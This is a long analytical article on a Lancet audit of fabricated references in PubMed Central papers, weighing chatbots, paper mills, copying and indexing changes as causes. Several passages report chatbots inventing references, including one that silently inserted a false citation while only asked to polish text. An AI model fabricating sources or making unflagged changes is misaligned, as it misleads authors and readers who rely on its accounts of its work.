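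Users of the free version of ChatGPT may have seen the rate of invented references rise. In August 2023 they had GPT-3.5, which invented 61% of its references. A year later, some of the librarians in Ettien's test reported that ChatGPT was giving them GPT-4o-mini, which invented 83%. That change would multiply the number of false references by about 1.4, well short of the 2.7-fold increase per AI-assisted paper between 2023 and late 2025. GPT-4o-mini also came out too late to have started a rise in journals in mid-2024.

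If models caused the rise, authors must have begun to take more references from them or to check fewer references, and experiments on models cannot measure either change. In a survey of 94 researchers by Xu and colleagues, 41.5% of authors admitted to copying reference entries without checking them. But those entries could have come from Google Scholar as easily as from a chatbot, and a single survey cannot show whether the habit has grown. Authors who ask a model to check their references may not be much safer. When Xu and colleagues gave their 13 models 100 references to judge, half of them valid, the models were right 38% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

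## What the fabricated references look like

The false references in the Lancet audit were hard to spot. According to CIDRAP, the letter describes them as correctly formatted, specific to the citing paper's topic, credited to real researchers and plausibly dated. Topaz told 林 that this is enough to get them past a first check. He told ThePrint that the team's basic test was whether the cited paper exists, so the team did not select references for looking convincing. But no news account says how many of the 4,046 references fit the letter's description.

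### The paper on urinary diversion

The team's main example is a 2025 paper in an open-access cancer journal. It is about two ways to join the ureters, the tubes from the kidneys, to a piece of small intestine that carries urine after surgeons remove a cancerous bladder. In the Bricker technique the surgeon attaches each ureter separately, and in the Wallace technique the surgeon joins the two together first. The team checked 30 of the paper's references and found that 18 were fabricated. All 18 fit this narrow subject, named real urologists and were dated 2023 or 2024. When 林 asked for the most extreme case, Topaz called this one the most typical, but most affected papers had only one or two fabricated references.

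None of the news accounts names the paper. *Comparative analysis of ureteroileal anastomotic stricture rates* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) fits the description. It compares the two techniques in 46 patients and appeared in *Frontiers in Oncology*. It may not be the same paper, because 32 of its 33 references have a PubMed ID and the audit team checked 30. Either way, its reference list is public and has the kind of mismatch the team looked for.

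Reference 6 is listed as a 2024 systematic review in *European Urology Focus*. Its PubMed ID leads to *Ureteroenteric strictures* (Christoph, Herrmann and colleagues, 2019), a study of 137 patients in *BMC Urology* with a different title and different authors. Reference 17 is listed as a 2023 article in *European Urology* called "Defining early morbidity of radical cystectomy". Its ID leads to *Bricker versus Wallace ureteroileal anastomosis* (Al-Nader, Krafft and colleagues, 2024), which appeared in another journal. The six authors listed in reference 17 are the first six on the real paper.

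Other oddities are visible without looking anything up. Of the 33 references, 31 are dated 2023 or 2024. Two references with different titles and authors list the same pages, 789–97 of volume 209 of the *Journal of Urology*, and a third lists those page numbers in volume 213. The text attributes one finding to "Kim et al. (2023)" and another to "Smith et al. (2023)", but the numbered references for both have other first authors and are dated 2024. Nobody called Kim appears in the list. Somebody may have replaced the author names in these references after writing the text.

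The identifiers are also evidence of how an invented paper gets a real PubMed ID. Judging by the journal codes in the DOIs, 28 of the 32 references with a DOI lead to a different journal from the one they name, and nearly all of these journals cover urology or surgery. Most likely, a person or a search tool looked for a real paper close to each reference and attached its identifier. Matching software would usually have stayed within the named journal, and made-up numbers would rarely have led to those two fields. The identifiers don't show who or what wrote the titles.

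### Ordinary mistakes and complete inventions

Topaz argues from the form of the references. He told 林 that the older mistakes damaged references to real articles. Xu and colleagues give an example from a 2021 conference paper, which cites "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR". No database lists that title, but the same two authors presented a paper at the named conference whose much longer title begins "Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks". When a language model fabricates a reference, it instead composes the whole reference to suit the request, and no such paper exists.

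This is a good reason to think that most of the 4,046 references are not careless slips, though a person could still have invented them deliberately. Models also produce damaged references to real papers, so those are not necessarily human mistakes.

*The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes a fabricated reference attributed to Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse who studies fabricated papers. Google Scholar notified him of a citation in the *International Dental Journal*, but he did not recognize the work. The title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 and never formally published. The reference gave the journal as *Nature*, and its DOI did not lead to the preprint. Cabanac reported it in January 2026 on PubPeer, a website for discussing published papers, and in March the dental journal corrected the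 reference to cite his preprint.

The dental paper was about using ChatGPT to estimate the carbon emissions of dental practices. Its co-author Brett Duane told Naddaf and Quill that the team had also used ChatGPT to help find references, and had checked them all. He called this one "a corrupted citation, originating from an LLM suggestion" that got in by accident during drafting. Duane thus confirmed that the reference came from a chatbot, but it has the form that Topaz associates with human carelessness. The Lancet team would have counted it as a reference error if their title search had found the preprint.

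Naser reports that models distort real papers much more often than they invent references outright. Excluding near matches that were probably real papers, about three-quarters of his hallucinated references were "near misses", which he describes as corrupted versions of real titles. Only about one in seven resembled no indexed publication. But he sorted them by a score that gives up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. An invented title that shared 30% of its words with a real one would get 18 points, and a matching author and year would bring the total to 58, within his range for near misses. Some near misses may therefore be invented papers with a real author's name.

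### References assembled from real parts

Joe Shockman, whose company Grounded AI sells a reference checker, calls references built from pieces of real ones "Frankenstein" citations. Naddaf and Quill examine one that GPT-4o produced, which cites a nonexistent 2022 article on single-session treatments for mental health in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*. The first listed author does publish on such treatments for teenagers, and the other two have written papers with her. Some of the title's words appear in the titles of their real papers. The volume number is plausible for 2022, the page numbers are plausible for that volume, and the DOI starts the way the journal's DOIs do.

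Someone who knows the field could check most of these details from memory and find nothing wrong. The author works on the subject, the journal publishes such articles, and the year is reasonable. Only the combination is false, and a reader has to look for the article to discover that. A search for the title would usually raise doubts within a minute, so Topaz, quoted by Columbia Nursing, goes too far in saying that a medical professional "has no way of knowing" that the evidence does not exist. But few readers have a reason to search for a reference that looks right, and many reviewers do not check either.

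The supposed author is one of the few people likely to notice. Cabanac knew that he had never published the work in *Nature*. Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn't updated article with fake reference* (2026) reports that a November 2025 paper in a pharmaceutical journal cited a non-existent *Nature* article under the name of Ivan Oransky, a cofounder of Retraction Watch. Others find out only if somebody tells them. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) describes Sarah Richardson's surprise when the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to her about a hallucinated citation involving her work.

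### What a classifier can detect

Naser also tested whether a program could recognize hallucinated references without looking anything up. He described each reference from his experiment on ten models by 27 features, including the length of the title, the number of authors, the year and the presence of a DOI. His best program had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.876, which means that it would give a randomly chosen hallucinated reference a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one 87.6% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. When he tested the program on references from models left out of its training, the average AUC was 0.834, ranging from 0.672 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini.

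Most of the best clues concern the authors. Hallucinated references listed 1.81 authors on average, compared with 2.07 for real ones, and only 5% included "et al.", compared with 22% of real ones. The strongest single clue was the year, which was about 15 months more recent on average in hallucinated references. Each clue is weak alone, with an AUC of 0.619 for the year and 0.580 for the number of authors, so the program depends on combining many of them.

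The program cannot distinguish references invented by people from those invented by models. Models wrote every reference in its training data, so it was trained only to separate their real references from their fabricated ones. Some of the signal may also come from Naser's scoring. A reference could get up to 20 points for matching authors, and the total score decided whether it counted as hallucinated, so one with missing or incomplete authors was more likely to get that label. Publication would also remove some clues, because journals have their own rules about how many authors to list before "et al."

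Even for finding fabricated references, the program would raise far too many false alarms. Its AUC of 0.876 is roughly what we would expect if it caught 80% of hallucinated references and wrongly flagged 20% of real ones. At those rates, if 27 of every 10,000 published references were fabricated, as Zhao and colleagues estimate for PubMed Central, the program would catch about 22 of them and flag about 2,000 real ones, so only about 1% of the flagged references would be fabricated.

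### Real researchers or invented names

Zhao and colleagues examined who is credited in hallucinated references in arXiv papers. Authors named in these references were 22.2% less likely than those in ordinary references to match the profile of any existing researcher. Those who did match had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than authors in comparable real references. They were also somewhat more likely to have male names. Hallucinated references listed fewer authors, as in Naser's experiment, and less often followed the custom in many sciences of putting the more established researcher last.

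A language model would be expected to favour prominent names, because they appear most often in its training text. A human forger would probably choose them too, since they make a reference more convincing. The real references in the same papers are more informative. Zhao and colleagues found that these also favoured prominent authors, compared with reference lists of the same length from the same field and month. If a person had added a few invented references to a list compiled in the usual way, the rest of the list should look normal. The pattern would make sense if a chatbot had supplied much of the list, but also if an inexperienced author knew only the famous names.

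A NeurIPS 2025 paper contains less convincing names, found by Xu and colleagues. The paper cites "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" by Alex Brown and James Wilson, in a *Journal of Software Engineering*. Xu and colleagues treat the generic names as a clear sign of a language model. A commenter on Retraction Watch's article reports more than 300 suspicious papers with a reference that lists both a "J. Doe" and a "J. Smith". Nobody has verified that count, and a search for placeholder names cannot show how common they are among false references.

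The 22.2% compares hallucinated references with ordinary ones and is not the share of names that are invented. If, for illustration, 90% of the authors in ordinary references matched a profile, about 70% of those in hallucinated references would still match one. Most of the names could therefore be real in both studies, which partly reconciles this result with the Lancet team's statement that the fabricated references credit real researchers.

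The audit kept only references with a PubMed ID, which could explain some of the remaining difference. If matching software attached many of the IDs, false references with real names were more likely to get one, because the first author is among the details used to identify an article. A reference to "J. Doe" would more often have gone without an ID and been left out of the audit. Attaching an ID may also change the names in a reference. In the paper by Ren and colleagues, the author names in reference 17 match the article its ID identifies, and the mentions of Kim and Smith in the text may be left over from earlier versions of two other references.

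The team could test this by sampling the 28.5 million references it dropped, finding the fabricated ones by hand, and comparing their authors with those in the 4,046. If invented names were much more common among the fabricated references it dropped, selection would be the likely reason.

Some invented names may point to a particular model. *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing* (Maiberg, 2026) reports on a study in which researchers at Samsung and the University of Warsaw found that language models asked to make up experts repeatedly use the same names, often in the same pairs, such as "Elena Vasquez" and "Marcus Chen". "Elena Vasquez" was especially common in text from Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers found 1,655 records with invented authors of this kind on Zenodo, a repository where anyone can post a document and get a DOI. Many human forgers are unlikely to have chosen the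 same pairs independently.

These names were credited on AI-written documents, however, and nobody seems to have searched reference lists for the same pairs. The lead author told Maiberg that the names may soon stop identifying particular models, because AI-written text containing them is entering every model's training data. The method would also miss fabricated references that credit real urologists.

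### Could a person have written them?

Good formatting, a relevant topic and real researchers' names are stronger evidence that a model made a fake reference if handmade fakes rarely have them. Suppose 90% of model-made fakes had all three features. If 60% of handmade fakes did too, finding them in a fake would multiply the odds that a model made it by only 1.5 (90 divided by 60). If only 10% of handmade fakes did, the odds would be multiplied by 9. The real percentage for handmade fakes is unknown, because nobody has collected a large set of fakes known to be handmade.

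People in the industry disagree about how distinctive the fakes are. Nick Morley, who co-founded Grounded AI, told Naddaf and Quill that his team saw different kinds of citation problems in 2025 than before language models spread, which he takes as evidence that AI is a leading cause. Comparing the two periods is the right approach, but he gave no figures, and his company sells a tool for finding such references. Kathryn Weber-Boer of the research-data company Digital Science said that human and machine errors often overlap.

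It can be hard to judge whether a reference is fabricated, as an example from Xu and colleagues shows. A 2024 security paper cites a 2018 article on detecting tampered computer chips, with a volume, issue and page number. The article is not in the journal's archive, and the volume and page do not match what the journal published that year. The reference looks like an AI invention, but the same group of researchers has cited it repeatedly, and Xu and colleagues suspect it is an internal or restricted document.

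A skilled forger could produce references like the 18 in the urinary-diversion paper from a list of urologists, a few recent titles to imitate and some believable page numbers. But there would usually be little reason to, because a PubMed search on the same subject would supply real references faster. A forger would have to invent a source only for a claim that no real paper supports.

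## What authors say about how false references got in

The form of a false reference rarely shows who wrote it, but the author who submitted the paper may know. Most authors who have publicly explained how a false reference got into their work were answering a journal, a university or a reporter after someone else had found the problem.

### Asking a chatbot to format references

*PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, published a commentary on immune tissue in the ageing brain in September 2025 and retracted it on 6 July 2026. According to 李 and 梅 (2026), in *谁的锅？* ("Whose fault is it?"), the commentary's two authors had the PubMed IDs of the papers they wanted to cite. They used Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to turn those IDs into formatted references and submitted the result unchecked. The journal's editors noticed citations they could not verify, and most of the dozen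 or so references matched nothing in public databases. The authors had also used AI to make a figure, which broke the journal's rules too.

A reference manager turns PubMed numbers into references by looking up each number and copying the record. A language model that doesn't look up the numbers has to make up a title that fits the conversation, because the digits don't indicate a paper's subject. Rao and Callison-Burch's test showed that models with search also make mistakes when they format references.

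Used this way, Copilot could produce the mismatch that the Lancet audit detects, a false title beside a real paper's PubMed ID. This is an inference, since 李 and 梅 do not say whether the IDs stayed with the references in print. The audit probably did not cover their commentary, because the open-access part of PubMed Central leaves out most *PNAS* articles. But other authors have presumably given chatbots the same task, and if they kept the IDs, the audit would have counted the resulting references as fabricated.

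This is a third way for a non-existent paper to get a real ID. A model can make up the ID along with the title, or a publisher's software can attach one later, but here the ID came first. It should then lead to a paper that supports the author's sentence. Most of the mismatched IDs in the paper by Ren and colleagues lead to the right field, which fits this pattern, though somebody could also have attached them afterwards. The audit's typical case fits less well because its ID leads to an unrelated article.

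Anyone with the list of 4,046 references could check how common this route is by comparing each citing sentence with the paper that the ID belongs to. This would also help in judging how much harm the references do. An author who started from a real paper's ID may have read that paper and described it correctly, in which case the evidence exists and only the reference is false.

### Asking a chatbot to find sources

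The *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted an article on AI in the pharmaceutical industry on 28 May 2026, eight months after publishing it. Retraction Watch (2026) reports that its only author was a high school student in Massachusetts. According to the retraction notice, he had used generative AI to "identify and understand referenced sources" and had not verified the references, several of which did not exist, before submission.

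A model used to identify sources can invent them, but one used only to explain papers the author already has cannot add a non-existent reference. The student agreed to the retraction but did not answer when Retraction Watch asked how the references got into the paper, so exactly how that happened remains unclear.

The case is also hard to classify as an innocent mistake. While the journal was investigating the references, someone alerted it to possible manipulation of the peer review, according to its notice, *Retraction*. Its publisher declined to give details. Unchecked AI output and manipulated review can evidently occur in the same paper, so evidence of one does not rule out the other.

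In July 2026 the same journal retracted a second article with false references, and even the identity of its author is in doubt. A post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, *Journal of Medical Ethics retracts article with fake AI-generated references* (2026), credits an article in *Bioethics* with exposing the retracted article. The post also quotes a reader, Johann Go, who pointed out that the author had submitted the retracted article from a French Yahoo email address.

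A Hong Kong case is better documented. In October 2025 the journal *China Population and Development Studies* published a paper on forty years of falling fertility in the city. At least 20 of its 61 references appeared not to exist, according to The Star's *Journal defends work with fake AI citations amid Hong Kong university probe* (2025), which carries a *South China Morning Post* report. According to The Standard's *Non existent AI generated references trigger HKU PhD paper investigation*, up to 24 were unverifiable. A social media user first made the allegation, saying a friend had told her about the references.

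The paper's corresponding author was Paul Yip, a professor and associate dean at the University of Hong Kong. He told reporters that the lead author, his PhD student, had used AI to help with the referencing and had not verified the results. He said he learned this from her only after he saw the allegations. One of the non-existent papers named Yip himself as an author, so he could have spotted it more easily than anyone. The manuscript had also passed two rounds of review.

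At first the journal acknowledged only "some mismatches and inaccuracies" and said that the paper's conclusions still held. Yip denied any breach of academic integrity. The university then investigated and confirmed that AI had generated non-existent references and that the student had not disclosed it. RTHK's *HKU confirms fake AI citations in research paper* (2025) reports that the journal retracted the paper in December at Yip's request, that Yip stepped down as associate dean, and that the student faced disciplinary proceedings. According to VnExpress' *Top-11 global university professor resigns after AI-generated fake citations found*, the publisher acknowledged in its retraction note that the editorial office had failed to check the references.

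This account is more reliable than one that rests only on an author's word because the university investigated, although its public statement gives the finding without the evidence. The Lancet team's method would probably have missed these references because it requires an ID that belongs to a real paper. Some had a DOI or a Google Scholar link, but the ones reporters tried did not work.

### Asking a chatbot only to polish or check

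Topaz told 林 that he had been using a chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal. He had not asked it for references, and because he knew that language models invent sources, he had checked all the citations. After several rounds of revision and checking, the journal's editor questioned a reference. It was false, and Topaz concluded that the chatbot had added it without flagging the change. He told Bove, who describes the text as a research paper, that the query came a few weeks after he had submitted it and that he "felt deeply embarrassed". The experience led him to begin the audit.

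He doesn't explain in either interview how his own checks missed the reference. He may have checked the list and then had the chatbot polish the text again. The story is convenient for his research because it makes a good introduction to the audit, but it is also unflattering for a specialist in AI, which makes it easier to believe. His case shows that a chatbot can put a false reference into a manuscript. That reference never reached print, but the retracted papers show that journals do publish some of them.

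A pharmaceutical paper published in November 2025 credits Ivan Oransky with a non-existent article in *Nature*. Five of its 17 references appear not to exist, and some identifiers lead to real papers on other subjects, including one about bone death in rabbits' hips. Mohammad Abdollahi, the paper's last author and the journal's editor-in-chief, told Retraction Watch that the two co-authors who edited the paper last had "just checked CHATGPT" for problems in the references, and that this had "caused issues" (*Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference to article*, 2025).

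If this is the whole explanation, ChatGPT must have replaced real references with false ones or added new ones while checking the list. That is possible, but Abdollahi was describing what two other people had done, and his journal was still investigating at the time. An earlier draft of the reference list would show whether it happened. The authors mentioned an AI tool in their acknowledgements only for "partial language editing" and said they had reviewed its output.

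The dental researchers in the previous section had asked ChatGPT to help find references, so the known tasks include finding, formatting, checking and polishing. The audit found no rise in 2023, when many authors already wrote with AI, so accidents from polishing alone, like Topaz's, were probably rare at first. But the audit would have missed any false references from polishing that had no PubMed ID.

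### What researchers report about their habits

Surveys can show whether the habits behind these cases are common. Xu and colleagues surveyed researchers alongside their audit of computer science conferences. They posted a link on social media and emailed 300 people chosen at random from the programme committees and author lists of leading conferences. Of the 97 responses, 94 were valid. Some people didn't answer every question, so the percentages are based on different numbers of respondents. The last column gives an approximate range for each percentage, allowing only for chance variation and treating the respondents as a random sample.

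| Habit | Share | Respondents | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools for research | 87.2% | 75 of 86 | 79 to 93% |
| Copy reference entries without checking them | 41.5% | 39 of 94 | 32 to 52% |
| Cite papers that AI suggested without reading them | 17.3% | 13 of 75 AI users | 10 to 27% |
| Do not check references thoroughly as reviewers | 76.7% | 23 of 30 reviewers | 59 to 88% |

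The respondents were not a random sample, since people who care about false references were probably more likely to answer. They also came largely from computer science, so the figures may not apply to medicine. Xu and colleagues suspect that respondents overstated how careful they are, because 86.7% reported a high level of checking, but 41.5% copy entries without checking them.

The 41.5% is the best-known result, but it is weak evidence about language models. Asked how they prepare references, 72.6% of respondents said they used Google Scholar's "Cite" button, 17.9% used publishers' websites and 4.8% copied entries from other papers. Fewer than 5% gave any other method, including chatbots. Most of the unchecked entries therefore probably came from databases, which rarely list nonexistent papers, although Google Scholar now includes some.

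Citing an AI-suggested paper without reading it is closer to how fabricated references would get in. An unread paper can still be real, and an author can confirm that it exists without reading it. But the habit could be much less common in medicine and still explain the audit's results, since little more than one unchecked reference per hundred papers could be enough.

An accident like Topaz's could happen to almost any of the AI users in the survey, because 74 of the 75 have AI polish their text, and 29.3% have it polish almost every sentence. 41.3% of these users encounter hallucinated references often or very often. Yet 80% of the reviewers said they had never suspected a false reference in a submission. Either few false references reach reviewers or reviewers overlook most of them. The second seems more likely, because so few reviewers check references thoroughly.

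Xu and colleagues also write that participants who used AI inserted invalid references at significantly higher rates than those who did not. That would be valuable evidence on cause, but the survey they describe asked about habits and opinions, so it could not measure how many invalid references anyone had published.

Publishers have run larger surveys, though mostly on how researchers use the tools. Holzwarth and colleagues cite a 2026 Wiley report in which more than 70% of respondents were using language models for help with writing in mid-2025. They say this agrees well with their own estimates for biomedical papers, and suspect that researchers use the models more than they admit. Elsevier's result on using AI to find recent research is more relevant to where references come from. Neither result shows how many people check what the models give them.

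Authors also disclose less AI use to journals than they report in surveys. Bove reports that one American medical journal found AI-generated text in 36% of its papers, but only 9% of researchers declared it when the journal asked before submission. In computing, *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* counted 38 untraceable references across four conferences in 2025. All four conferences required authors to disclose their use of AI, but none of the papers acknowledged using it to generate references.

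### How far these accounts can be trusted

The known cases are too few and too unusual to show what share of the 4,046 references came from chatbots. When Topaz's team did the audit, 98.4% of the 2,810 affected papers had been neither corrected nor retracted. Journals might have published explanations for the other 45 or so, but not every notice gives one.

People also tend to notice the worst papers. Jessica Waite, a hospital librarian in England, became suspicious when a colleague could not find two recent references from an article about mental health after bowel surgery. She checked the cited journal issues and found different articles there, she told Retraction Watch (*Librarian finds ‘preposterous number’ of fake references in paper from Springer Nature*, 2026). Twelve of the article's 14 references did not exist, compared with about a third in the Hong Kong paper. Most affected papers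 in the audit, however, had only one or two fabricated references, so a reader could look up several others without finding anything wrong. Topaz's commentary and the dental paper are the closest to this typical case, since a single false reference was found in each.

More cases are coming to light partly because more people are looking. Retraction Watch reported in November 2025 that tips about fake references had risen sharply that year. The legal analyst Damien Charlotin has built a much larger collection of 1,459 legal decisions that mention inaccurate AI-generated content. According to Bove, he started the project when such cases appeared two or three times a month, and a year later there were about five a day. Greater attention may explain some of that growth too, but with so many legal cases, it is hard to dismiss the scientific ones as freak accidents.

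Authors who have been caught also have a reason to blame software. The definition of research misconduct includes intent, as someone quoted by Retraction Watch points out, so an author who says that a chatbot supplied a false reference is admitting to carelessness rather than fraud. A paper mill's customer, who may not know where the references came from, could give the same excuse.

But authors who blame a chatbot can also be punished. Yip lost his deanship, and his student faced discipline for AI use that she had not disclosed. An author whose false reference looks like a typing error may do better to call it one. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, denied that references in her recent book were fabricated, and Sweden's national committee on research misconduct dismissed the case against her, according to Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against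 AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026). Authors' explanations could therefore exaggerate or understate the role of language models.

Most of the other authors in the audit have said nothing. Topaz told ThePrint that many of them had probably made honest mistakes with AI tools, but he based this on the small number of fabricated references in each paper. News accounts of the audit do not mention any attempt to ask the authors. His team could take a random sample of the 2,810 papers and ask their authors for explanations, old drafts and saved chats. A draft would show when the reference first appeared, and a chat could show whether a model wrote it. Many authors would not reply, especially those with something to hide. But saved chats from even a few dozen papers would be harder to dispute than any of the public explanations so far.

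## Other explanations for the rise

Any explanation for the rise has to account for about 47 additional fabricated references per 10,000 papers by the end of 2025, and for the lack of a rise in 2023. The Lancet letter mentions busier paper mills and changes in indexing. Ordinary carelessness and database quirks are also possible causes. Some of these could have raised the rate without language models, while others could have done so only once people started using them.

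### Paper mills

The clearest sign of a paper mill in the audit is a group of 11 papers that one surgical journal published in 2025. CIDRAP reports that the same two people were the core co-authors of all 11, and that the papers contained 15 fabricated references in total. The references were about diagnostic tests based on the gene-editing method CRISPR, AI-guided nanovaccines, and gut bacteria as markers of disease. Few researchers work on all of these topics, and even fewer would publish the results in a surgical journal. Topaz told 林 that batches like this worried him more than any single bad paper.

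The group looks suspicious, but it isn't a typical mill product. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (*The BMJ*, January 2026) reports that mills create author groups who have never worked together. Eleven papers by the same pair look more like two people publishing as fast as they can, perhaps with help from a mill or a chatbot. The other author slots could still have been for sale. In any case, the 15 references are only 0.4% of the 4,046.

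Paper mills would have had to increase their output about thirteenfold in two years to cause the rise without changing their methods, and no measurement of mill activity shows growth close to that.

The best recent figures come from Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*. They counted papers that mention any of 36 health datasets, many of which anyone can download and run through a standard analysis. They then compared the counts for 2025 with forecasts from a model fitted to the counts for 2014 to 2022. For nine datasets, the count was above the forecast's 95% range and the papers showed signs of mass production, such as formulaic titles. For example, 69% of the 2025 papers using the US public-health database CDC WONDER had "trends" in the title, up from 20% in 2022. Papers using the nine datasets rose threefold, from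 7,655 in 2022 to 23,005 in 2025, which was 11,577 more than forecast. Papers mentioning "genomics", the comparison group, rose 1.4-fold.

A threefold rise is probably too high an estimate for paper mills in general, because Spick and colleagues chose datasets that had grown unusually fast. They also did not examine the papers one by one, so their total includes honest work.

The *BMJ* study covers a longer period, from 1999 to 2024. Its program compared cancer papers with 2,202 retracted paper-mill papers and flagged 261,245 of 2,647,471 (9.87%) as similar. *The Universal Law of Academic Capital* (2026), which reports these results, treats the share as a conservative lower bound on fraud. That is hard to justify, because if the program wrongly flagged just 5% of honest papers, about half of the flagged papers would be false alarms. The growth is more informative than the level. It was exponential,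 with a roughly constant percentage increase each year. If fabricated references had followed the same curve, they would have increased steadily through 2023 instead of staying flat and then rising sharply. *The Landscape of problematic papers in the field of non-coding RNA* (2025) cites evidence that fraudulent publication is growing faster than legitimate research, but that does not imply a thirteenfold increase in two years.

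Even if paper mills had produced every fabricated reference in 2023 and then tripled their output by the end of 2025 without changing their methods, the rate would have risen only from 4 to 12 per 10,000 papers. That increase of 8 is about a sixth of the actual increase of 47.

Mills produce enough papers to have caused the whole rise if their methods did change. The audit covered roughly 790,000 papers from 2025. If mills wrote 1.5 to 5% of them, the range given earlier for the world's scientific literature, they wrote about 12,000 to 39,000. The audit found about 1,700 papers with fabricated citations that year, so mills could account for all of them if 4 to 14% of mill papers contained one.

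Paper mills' older methods gave them little reason to cite non-existent papers. The *BMJ* study describes templates of ready-made sentences in which only the technical terms changed, and notes that mills often cite their own earlier products. Those products are real publications, even if the science in them is bad. Citing them also raises the citation counts of the customers who bought them, which a citation to a non-existent paper cannot do.

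A paper mill that uses a language model to write its text could easily start producing fabricated references by accident. *AI-Generated Scientific Papers*, a commentary from January 2026, describes mills that take data from public databases, run standard analyses and add AI-written introductions and discussions. Authors do much of their citing in those two sections. But there is little direct evidence of what happens inside mills. *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, a study of papers based on the US health survey NHANES, says only that mills may adopt AI-supported production. Spick and colleagues attribute the surge partly to AI, but they did not test the papers for AI-written text. Mills probably do use language models, because they sell cheap manuscripts and the models can write them, but this is an inference from their incentives.

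Paper mills do not explain the late start either. Spick and colleagues date the acceleration in NHANES papers to late 2022, well over a year before the fabrication rate began to climb. If mills started using language models that early, they must have first used them for something other than references, as other authors apparently did.

The thin spread of fabricated references is only limited evidence against mills. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of PubMed Central papers with at least half of their references unmatched rose by only 0.018 percentage points, while the share with up to a tenth unmatched rose by 1.43 points. This rules out a large contribution from mills that let a chatbot invent whole bibliographies. But the 11 surgical papers averaged 1.4 fabricated references each, the same as affected papers in the audit as a whole, so mills can evidently spread false references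 as thinly as other authors do.

Knowing whether the affected papers share authors or wording would be more useful. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, last authors who cited non-existent works had increased their output faster than matched authors, but by a factor of only 1.33 in PubMed Central, compared with 3.13 on the social science server SSRN. If mill customers accounted for most of the fabricated references, we would expect a large increase in biomedicine, where mills do much of their business. This is only a rough test, because the buyer of a paper is not always its last author.

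Fields that paper mills have already damaged would provide a better test. In research on non-coding RNA (RNA that does not carry instructions for making proteins), journals have retracted 1.92% of papers, compared with an average of 0.08% across disciplines. If mills fabricated references without language models, papers in this field should have had an unusually high rate of fabricated references in 2023. If its rate was ordinary in 2023 and rose from 2024, the mills probably changed how they write.

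### Ordinary error and copying

Researchers were citing non-existent papers long before chatbots were available. The best-known case is "The art of writing a scientific article" by Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton, supposedly published in 2000. The publisher Elsevier had made the article up to show authors how to format a reference. Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017), in *The mystery of the phantom reference*, found 398 papers in Web of Science, a citation index, that cited the made-up article.

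A sample reference spread through a conference template that laid out a complete paper, from title to reference list. Authors were supposed to replace the text with their own, but some left the reference in. Nearly 90% of the citing papers were in conference proceedings, mostly in Elsevier's *Procedia* series, where fewer than one paper in 200 included the reference. Some authors appear to rely on the article. Of the 12 widely cited papers that Harzing and Kroonenberg could read, eight cite it to support a statement on an unrelated subject. They suspect that the mistake was hard to notice because numbered references do not show the title in the text.

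The number of citations depended on how many authors used the template. It fell from 74 in 2016 to 19 by October 2017, after Elsevier stopped accepting new proposals for the two proceedings series with most of the cases. In *The phantom reference strikes again*, Harzing (2019) counted more than 500 citations in total but found that the number from journal articles had stayed fairly stable from year to year.

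Tay discusses a non-existent paper on education policy that did not come from a template. It has 43 citations in Google Scholar, some from papers dated 2019 and 2021. The supposed authors have published on similar subjects, so somebody may have merged two real papers or misremembered one, and others may then have copied the citation. Tay warns that the citing papers come from poor sources whose dates may be wrong. But copying citations is common. He cites a 2003 estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury that only about 20% of authors who cite a paper have read it.

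These cases show that people can produce and spread fabricated references unaided. They probably explain part of the 2023 rate of four per 10,000 papers, but they don't explain the rise. If one author in a thousand forgets to delete a sample reference every year, the rate per paper stays the same. For the rate to increase thirteenfold, authors would have to make such mistakes thirteen times as often, or something new would have to supply them with false references.

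Copying can multiply false references, but a steady habit of copying multiplies them equally in every period. Let *o* be the number of newly invented references per 10,000 papers, and suppose that each false reference in print leads to *r* copies on average, where *r* is less than 1. The copies are themselves copied, so in the long run:

total = o + or + or² + … = o ÷ (1 − r)

If *r* is 0.2 in both 2023 and 2025, copying adds a quarter to each year's total and so doesn't contribute to the rise. For copying alone to produce the rise, *r* would have to go from zero to about 0.92, meaning that nearly every false reference led to another. The same titles would turn up in many papers. The false references in the audit instead fit the narrow subject of each citing paper, which suggests that most were new. Counting the distinct titles among the 4,046 false references would show whether they were.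 If a chatbot invented the original, its copies are also a result of language models, even when the author who copied it never used one.

The letter reports ordinary mistakes in about one reference in four, so these mistakes cannot have become thirteen times as common. The audit checked about 393,000 references per 10,000 papers. At that rate, nearly 100,000 of them would contain mistakes, compared with four that were fabricated in 2023. Ordinary mistakes could have raised the measured rate of fabrication only if the audit's filters had started to let more of them through, and the team applied the same filters to papers from every year.

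### Changes in what PubMed Central contains

The fabrication rate is an average over all the papers in the archive's open-access part, so it would rise if a larger share of them were of a kind that often has false references. Growth in the number of papers would not be enough to raise it, and the National Library of Medicine's *About PMC* page shows no unusual growth. PubMed Central added 1.02 million articles in the US fiscal year ending in September 2023, 0.90 million in fiscal 2024 and 1.02 million in fiscal 2025.

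The mix of papers in the library changed on 30 January 2023, when it began to add preprints of all research funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), as its *NIH Preprint Pilot* page explains. The only preprints it had included before then were about COVID-19. The lack of peer review could make preprints more likely to contain false references, so Zhao and colleagues removed them from their PubMed Central sample. They still found the rise. The change also came at the start of the flat year, well before the rate began to climb in mid-2024. The NIH's new public access policy, which also affects what authors deposit, took effect in July 2025, about a year after the climb began.

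A change in the mix of article types could explain only a small part of the rise. Even if every paper in 2023 had been an ordinary article and every paper in 2025 a review, that change would have raised the rate by only 57%.

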